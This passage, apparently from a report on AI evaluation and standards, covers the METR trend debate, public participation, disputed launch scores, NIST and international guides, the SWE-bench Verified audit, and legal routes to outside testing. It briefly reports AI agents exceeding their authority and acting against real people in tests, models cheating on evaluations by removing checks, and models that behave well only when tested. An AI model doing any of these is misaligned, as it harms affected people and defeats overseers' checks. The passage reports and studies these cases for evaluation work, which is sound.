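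In its January list, METR puts more weight on the long-term trend than on any single model. A later analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), partly supports this. Allowing for errors in the human completion times always changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but it could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

But a reliable trend can still be hard to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart, so a straight line there doesn't necessarily mean that ability is growing steadily.

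In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that we learn "almost nothing" from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace many knowledge workers. That goes too far, since a steady rise across several orders of magnitude is some evidence of growing ability at software tasks. But he is right that such results need support from more realistic work before anyone applies them to whole jobs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared extrapolations of the chart with OpenAI's data on its internal tasks. The length of task that OpenAI's systems could handle at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than in the extrapolations.

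METR updated the chart in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. This gives readers an example of work that the original chart didn't cover.

### Can the public help to set the questions?

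Many people looked to METR's chart to learn what AI would do to their jobs, which it wasn't designed to show. One remedy is to involve the public before designing the test. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) distinguish first-order effects, such as whether an answer is accurate, from second-order effects, the longer-term consequences of people using the system. They argue that benchmarks are poorly suited to measuring second-order effects and propose several methods that involve the public.

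In stakeholder engagement, evaluators first identify the groups an AI system is most likely to harm. The greater the risk, the more influence these groups get, ranging from receiving information to sharing in decisions. In co-creation, members of these groups work with the designers from the beginning and help decide how to monitor the finished system.

In field testing, hundreds or thousands of people use a system over several days or weeks. Researchers randomly assign participants to different versions and record how participants use the answers. In public red teaming, people without expertise in attacking AI try to make it fail under controlled conditions. They may find problems that experts wouldn't think to look for, such as a chatbot misunderstanding a local dialect.

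A benchmark for a hypothetical chatbot that advises people on welfare benefits might measure how often it states the eligibility rules correctly. Claimants might suggest counting missed deadlines too, and a field test could then show that people who get a correct but complicated answer often give up on their application. Neither result would replace the other, since people could also apply on time because of wrong advice.

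*Reality Check* is a position paper, so it argues for these methods without demonstrating that they produce better evaluations. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the work is slow and expensive, and that red teamers need psychological protection because they may see violent or abusive material. Even feedback from thousands of people doesn't automatically show how AI affects democracy or the economy.

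Existing evaluations already involve the public in more limited ways. ARC Prize's 500 testers provided a human baseline but didn't choose what the games should measure. Visitors to Arena choose their own prompts, but software developers are overrepresented among them, so an open invitation doesn't guarantee a representative set of questions. Schwartz and colleagues recommend recruiting red teamers beyond the usual settings for this reason.

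The public can probably contribute most to deciding which harms matter and how many errors are acceptable. Schwartz and colleagues observe that benchmarks rarely define adequate performance for a given policy. Deciding how many wrongly refused benefit claims to tolerate takes more than technical knowledge, and claimants have a strong case for taking part. They would be much less help writing a test of whether a model can assist with a biological weapon.

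### Publication as evidence and as advertising

Publication lets outsiders check companies' claims without special access. For *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that several scores had changed within hours. Astra's reported hallucination rate fell from 4.2% to 2% and later returned to 4.2%. The changes made Anthropic's models look worse in some cases and better in others. OpenAI told Forlini that it had corrected the numbers to reflect its best estimate of the available model's performance, and that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points.

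OpenAI's draft for journalists listed Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, but the published post listed it as over 99.9%. ARC Prize's table includes a score of 98.6% at max effort and 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the best of the six results. Its post states that scores are the maximum at any effort level. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at the AI company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are common but companies should report what they changed.

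Forlini could find the changes because the scores were public, but two Stanford researchers told her that the system card didn't even give the number of questions in the hallucination test. Without that number, readers can't tell whether a drop from 4.2% to 2% could have been chance, because it would be about four answers on a 200-question test but 440 on a test of 20,000.

Companies also have commercial reasons to publish high scores, which can attract customers and staff. But good results on a narrow test can make people too confident about a system in general. OpenAI reported in its launch post that Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases in a test inspired by the Hugging Face attack, compared with 48% for Sol without production safeguards. A reader might conclude that Astra never exceeds its authority, but it did so in UK AISI's supply-chain simulation.

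Outside evaluators can also give a company more credibility than their work supports. SecureBio tested Astra before release, but it disclosed that OpenAI had provided only four of the five agreed business days of testing, NPR reported. According to the AEF-1 standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio had to narrow its assessment, so its involvement is weaker evidence of safety than readers may assume.

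Disclosures like this also give legislators specific information they can use. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the law should require third-party evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. It is less clear how often legislators use the evaluations themselves rather than news of incidents. A rule setting a minimum testing period would be simple to write, and the four days SecureBio had for testing are a better argument for it than any score in its report.

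## How do evaluation practices become standards?

Even if a law gave outside evaluators at least 20 business days, two evaluators could run different tests and describe them so differently that nobody could compare the results. A standard can cover the test, the procedure for running it, the format of the report, or the qualifications of the people who do the work. The table shows how much each kind of standard leaves to the evaluators' judgment when two of them examine the imaginary security model.

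| What is standard | What the two evaluators share | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| The test | The same 200 tasks and scoring rule | Tools, time limits, effort spent on prompts |
| The procedure | The same steps in the same order | The tasks, and therefore the scores |
| The report format | The same facts in the same places | The quality of the work behind them |
| The evaluator's qualifications | A minimum level of skill and independence | Almost everything about the particular test |

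NIST's AITE programme standardises the test by giving every model the same hidden data and supplying the metrics and scoring. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme will grow in four phases, and that NIST warned against reading too much into early results from a small number of datasets. STREAM and audit cards are templates that standardise the report, while AEF-1 sets conditions for outside evaluators' work. A firm that has only filled in a reporting template can truthfully say it "follows a standard", and a customer may think its model passed a standard test.

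### From a published method to a rule

A practice usually starts as a published method. For example, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) makes eight recommendations for improving the construct validity of benchmarks, starting with a clear definition of what is being measured. If other researchers find a method useful, someone adds it to shared software, which may cut the time needed to repeat it from weeks to hours. Government institutes write guidance based on what good evaluators already do, and formal standards bodies turn some of that guidance into standards. Legislators and buyers can then refer to the standards in laws and contracts.

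The early stages can go quickly. Bean and colleagues published their paper in November 2025. In December, CAISI invited members of the International Network and companies to San Diego to discuss best practice in automated evaluations. NIST says the preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts. In July 2026, UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the Network's first finished guide, which lists Bean and colleagues' paper in its bibliography.

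The group is small, which is one reason for the speed. At least ten of the guide's 27 references come from governments or institutes that belong to the Network. When people who work together agree on a method, their scores become easier to compare, but their agreement is not independent evidence that the method works.

The stages also don't always happen in this order. The EU required valid and reproducible evaluations in 2025, before the Network had agreed on how to run even the simplest kind.

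### NIST's drafts and the route to ISO

The Network built its guide largely on NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. This draft covers how to choose benchmarks, run them, and analyse and report the results. NIST calls the practices preliminary and voluntary, and asked commenters which were established and which were still emerging. The comment period closed in March 2026. In July the Network still cited the document as an initial public draft, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version by late November.

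A formal international standard has to go through a standards body. For AI, the main one is SC 42, a joint subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Dunietz explains in *AI Standards Zero Drafts* that people want AI standards as soon as possible but also want a very wide range of experts to help write them. To address this, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collects comments first and then writes a "zero draft", a detailed proposal that is already well developed when NIST gives it to a standards body.

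NIST chose two topics for its pilot. The first zero draft, on public documentation of models and datasets, came out in July 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). The second will cover testing, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST published an outline of it in 2025 and still listed only the outline on 30 July 2026.

Even a complete zero draft would be far from an international standard. According to NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), the draft will go to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. INCITS/AI would then have to propose it as a project, and SC 42 would have to accept it, before the usual negotiations began. From then on, NIST expects to have no more influence than a typical contributor.

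The outline concentrates on terms that people often confuse and does not prescribe test methods, because NIST thinks those are changing too fast. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, while validation checks whether it meets the needs of the people who will use it. A customer-service chatbot that always quotes the refund policy correctly might meet its specification but fail validation because customers still can't work out how to get their money back. Testing, which follows a fixed and repeatable procedure, is one method of evaluation, and user interviews are another.

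NIST modelled the outline's structure partly on ISO/IEC 42001, a published standard for how an organisation manages its AI. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. A company can get this certificate without anyone testing its models for particular dangers, so the certificate is evidence about the company's management more than about its models.

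NIST is also working on guidance outside the ISO process. In *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), it proposes a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals. Two hospitals using the method might design completely different tests, which could suit both hospitals but would not give them a common score. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST asks for comments on a draft about uplift, the extra help a person gets from a model beyond what they could already do. "SI" apparently stands for "super intelligence", a term also used in CAISI's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

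| Document | Subject | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Automated benchmarks | Initial draft from January; no sign of a final version |
| NIST AI 200-2 (TEVV-Athlon) | Designing custom assessments | Initial draft from August; comments closed 6 October |
| NIST SP 2400-801 | Uplift | Initial draft from 24 November; comments open until 22 February |
| NIST zero draft on documentation | Public information about models and datasets | Initial draft from July; comments closed 16 September |
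| NIST zero draft on testing and evaluation | Terms and a general framework | Still an outline on 30 July |
| International Network's guide | Automated evaluations of models | Finished in July; guidance, without the status of a formal standard |

### The international guide, step by step

The only finished document in the table is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Its steps follow the order of an evaluator's work, starting with the objective. The evaluator should know the objective before looking at any tasks, because comparing two models for a buyer differs from finding out whether a model would help criminals.

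Next, she defines the construct, the specific ability she wants to measure. "Cyber skill" is too vague for someone else to judge whether a task belongs in the test, so she needs something like "finding and exploiting one flaw in a small program without human help." Readers can also tell from this definition that the result won't cover attacks on defended networks. If the construct has parts, she should measure them separately. Otherwise, a model that finds every flaw but can't exploit any would get the same zero as a model that finds none.

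She then surveys existing benchmarks and reads some of their questions. A benchmark can't separate strong models if they all answer nearly every question correctly, and it may measure memory if its answers have leaked. She should also decide whether a machine will grade the answers. The Network warns that automating can push evaluators towards whatever is easy for a machine to score. For example, a program can easily check whether a model's attack worked, but it is harder for a program to check whether the model's explanation would let a novice repeat the attack. If she automates the grading, she should compare the grades with human judgements on a representative sample.

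The protocol specifies how the model receives the tasks and how the evaluator scores its answers. The Network wants every model scored the same way but is more flexible about prompts and settings. An evaluator who wants to know the most each model can do may adapt the prompts and settings to that model, but should document every change and its effect.

She should tune the prompts on tasks that don't count towards the final score. As a starting point, the Network suggests using two to five tasks for a first look, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the reported result. With 200 tasks, this would leave about 50 for the result. At a success rate of 65%, the standard error would be about 6.7 percentage points, compared with 3.4 if all 200 counted, and the 95% interval would run from roughly 52% to 78%.

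That is a large loss for a small benchmark. The Network acknowledges that the percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of tuning tasks typically matters more. If 40 tasks were enough for tuning, the evaluator could report results on the other 160, with a standard error of about 3.8 points.

Before the full run, the evaluator tests the code on a few tasks and checks that it saves complete logs. She keeps debugging during the run. She looks for cheating, such as finding the answers online or removing a check the model can't pass, and for signs that the model has detected that it is being tested. She also has to consider whether the company hosting the model has changed it, for instance by compressing it to save money.

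The Network suggests catching a degraded model by comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large differences. This check is useful, but it can bias the outcome, because an evaluator who looks for bugs only when her score differs from the developer's will miss errors that happen to bring the two closer. Checking a random sample of logs regardless of the score would reduce this risk.

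The guide covers existing tests of ability that a machine can grade. The Network left out how to design new tests and how to interpret results. It also excluded tests of safeguards and propensities, assessments that need domain experts, uplift studies and open-world evaluations. Much of the advice also applies to agents, but the guide leaves the additional problems of testing them to other publications.

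These omissions matter because they include the kinds of evidence behind some of the most important decisions of 2026. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it tended to behave, which the guide does not cover. UK AISI discovered during an agentic test that its agents had acted against real people. AISI says the Network's next guidance will focus particularly on agents.

The Network also hasn't decided which steps an evaluator with little money should put first. In a separate paper that AISI summarises, France's evaluation institute, INESIA, recommends first asking which results would change somebody's decision, then running a light test and testing more thoroughly if it finds something. This saves money, but a light test can miss an ability that appears only after careful elicitation, so finding nothing is a weak reason to stop.

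### What shared software settles

Shared software makes many of these steps easier. Inspect, developed by UK AISI, and Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, send tasks to a model, handle errors and save logs. Both include many public benchmarks. The International Network recommends such packages because evaluators make fewer mistakes than when they write everything themselves, and a second team can repeat the test more easily.

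Two teams that use Inspect can still get different scores for the same model. One may give the model more computation for reasoning or use a hosting company that runs a compressed version. Evaluators often set a model's "temperature", which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero to make its answers repeatable. The Network points out that answers can still vary under identical settings, partly because of how hosting companies process several requests together.

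Software also cannot establish that a test measures the right thing. A badly designed test runs just as smoothly in Inspect as a good one. Shared software can spread mistakes too. If the installed copy of a benchmark has wrong answers for ten questions, every team that uses it will mark correct answers to those questions as wrong. Readers may then take the agreement between the teams' scores as confirmation that the scores are right.

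Openness makes such mistakes easier to find. Ghosh, ariG23498 and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* that private methods, code and data are harder for others to scrutinise or build on. But developers can train on open questions. Max Fenkell of the data company Scale AI argues in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones.

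Scale followed that principle when it built DualChem, its new chemistry benchmark, with CAISSI. The benchmark has 600 questions about chemistry that could serve good or bad purposes, such as how to synthesise a protein. Scale tested about 30 models. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. Even when a model recognised that a question could be dangerous, it usually answered.

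Scale wants DualChem to show how much a model helps a novice, but a score on written questions is only indirect evidence of that. A novice may misunderstand a correct answer or already be able to find it in a textbook. An uplift study would have to compare what people achieve with and without the model.

If an evaluator publishes its code but keeps most of its questions secret, outsiders can find bugs in the code but not wrong answers in the key to the secret questions. An independent reviewer would need to inspect the secret questions and their answers to find those.

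### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified shows that a test can become a standard before anyone has checked it well enough. It has 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model has to change the code, and automated tests check whether the change solves the problem. OpenAI released this version in 2024, after human programmers had screened the problems, and it became one of the most widely used ways to compare coding models.

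In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems. At least 59.4% of those audited had flawed test cases that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. It said the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

OpenAI's audit found flaws in about 82 of the 138 problems it examined, which is 59.4% of that group and 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 problems. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, and tests that reject correct work should be especially common among those. The 16.4% figure is a minimum, because the other 362 problems may have flaws too. Some of their tests might accept wrong solutions, which would be hard to find by examining problems that models fail.

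Even 82 flawed problems can distort a comparison between strong models. If the tests for these problems accepted only the original programmers' solutions, a perfect programmer who had never seen those solutions would score about 83.6%, and a model that had memorised them could score higher. The flaws might matter much less for weak models, which would fail many of these problems anyway.

Human screening, the reason the benchmark was called "Verified", hadn't prevented this. OpenAI proposed SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI, as a replacement, but later withdrew support for that too. A law that required a particular score on either benchmark would have kept that benchmark in use after its main supporter had stopped supporting it. Legislators can avoid this by specifying the ability that matters and leaving the choice of test to a body that can replace the test quickly.

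### When a practice becomes a duty

Companies choose whether to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, but it gives them a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The International Network notes that an appendix to the Code's safety chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

For the 200 security tasks, internal validity would fail if a bug in the harness rejected correct answers. External validity would fail if success on small programs didn't carry over to real attacks, and reproducibility would fail if a second team couldn't obtain a similar result. These requirements will still apply when a benchmark goes out of date. But evaluators often can't yet demonstrate external validity. According to NIST, how well tests before release predict a system's performance and risks afterwards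 is an open research question. Regulators will therefore have to decide how much evidence is enough, and they may decide differently for different developers.

Contracts can impose duties without a new law. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that NIST and the General Services Administration (GSA) planned guidelines and checklists for other agencies as part of their March 2026 agreement on procurement. Separately, the GSA drafted a contract clause that would let the government evaluate suppliers' systems for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chose.

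Suppliers that want government business would have to accept such a clause, so it could change practice faster than a voluntary guide. It would also give the government a lot of discretion. Suppliers can challenge a safety test when its method is published, but they can't prepare for a test of "other factors" that the government has yet to name, or easily dispute it.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is much weaker. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it, and NPR reports that they pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The pledge is voluntary, and the quoted wording would allow either a six-month investigation or a review lasting a few days. Someone would also have to define "independent" before anyone could say that a company had broken its promise.

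Bills in Illinois (SB 315) and California (SB 813 and AB 1405) also address outside checks, and the two Californian bills deal with who does the checking. The 2025 text of AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state and that the public be able to report auditors' misconduct. A public register would help companies find auditors and help the state notice repeated complaints, but enrolment alone doesn't show that an auditor can recognise a flawed test.

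### Licensed verifiers and the limits of a certificate

California's SB 813 drew on the idea of independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government would license to check AI systems. The government would decide which risks are unacceptable, the organisations would work out how to test for them, and the government could withdraw the licence of any organisation that did this badly. Under the bill's 2025 text, the state's attorney general would have approved the organisations, and their certificate would have helped a developer defend itself against lawsuits over injury or damaged property.

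This arrangement would allow methods to improve without a new law each time. If a benchmark turned out to be as flawed as SWE-bench Verified, a licensed organisation could drop it the same week. Several organisations could also try different methods. But developers might choose the most lenient organisation, particularly if they paid for the work themselves. The government would have to check the organisations' work, for example by secretly giving them a system with known faults and seeing whether they found them.

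A harder problem is that a finding in one setting may not hold in another. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure results reveal much beyond the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel of Stanford added that results become less certain as evaluators move from a model to a complete system and then to several agents working together, because each step adds sources of variation.

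NIST's distinction between verification and validation helps show what a licensed organisation could certify. Suppose the organisation tests a medical chatbot in English and verifies that it meets its specification for safe advice about doses. A hospital then connects the chatbot to its patient records and lets nurses use it in Spanish. The certificate is still accurate, but it doesn't cover mistakes the chatbot makes when it reads the records or answers in Spanish. NIST notes that validation requires knowledge of the user and the context. The developer usually lacks that knowledge, while the hospital lacks the developer's technical understanding of the model.

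The certificate should therefore name the model version, the language, the connected tools, the intended users and an expiry date. The hospital could then test only the differences, which would be much cheaper than starting again. These limits would matter even more if a certificate gave legal protection. Without them, a developer could use a test of the English chatbot to defend itself after an accident with the Spanish one.

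### Comparable scores or better methods?

Common standards let buyers compare products, save small evaluators from developing every method themselves, and make it harder for a developer to choose the one test that makes its model look best. But if all evaluators use the same method and it can't detect models that behave well only during tests, none of them will notice the problem. A shared test also gives every developer a reason to improve its score on that test, which can make the score a less reliable measure (Goodhart's law).

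A pass mark adds another risk, because a system that falls short of the standard can pass by luck. Suppose a standard tries to exclude systems that succeed less than 80% of the time by requiring at least 40 correct answers out of 50. A system with a true success rate of 75% will still pass about 26% of the time. If the developer may try up to three times with new questions, the chance of at least one pass rises to about 60%. A standard therefore has to limit retakes, require a longer test or make developers report every attempt. Even a system that does succeed 80% of the time fails one question in five, which may be acceptable for film recommendations but not for drug doses.

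Some things are safe to standardise early. Evaluators can report the model version, the number of attempts and who paid for the evaluation whichever test they use, and this information would still be useful if the test later turned out to be poor. Basic terms can also be standardised early, although NIST's long work on its outline shows that even definitions take time. Methods for testing agents and propensities are changing much faster. Governments could require developers to explain and justify their methods in these areas now, and prescribe particular methods only after several teams have obtained similar results with different tests.

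When a decision can't wait, a temporary standard is better than none. A government that has to approve a system next month, for example, can adopt an imperfect test, set a date on which it expires unless somebody reviews it, and pay a team to look for faults in the meantime. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified about 18 months after releasing it. By then, developers had published many scores that they could no longer fully trust.
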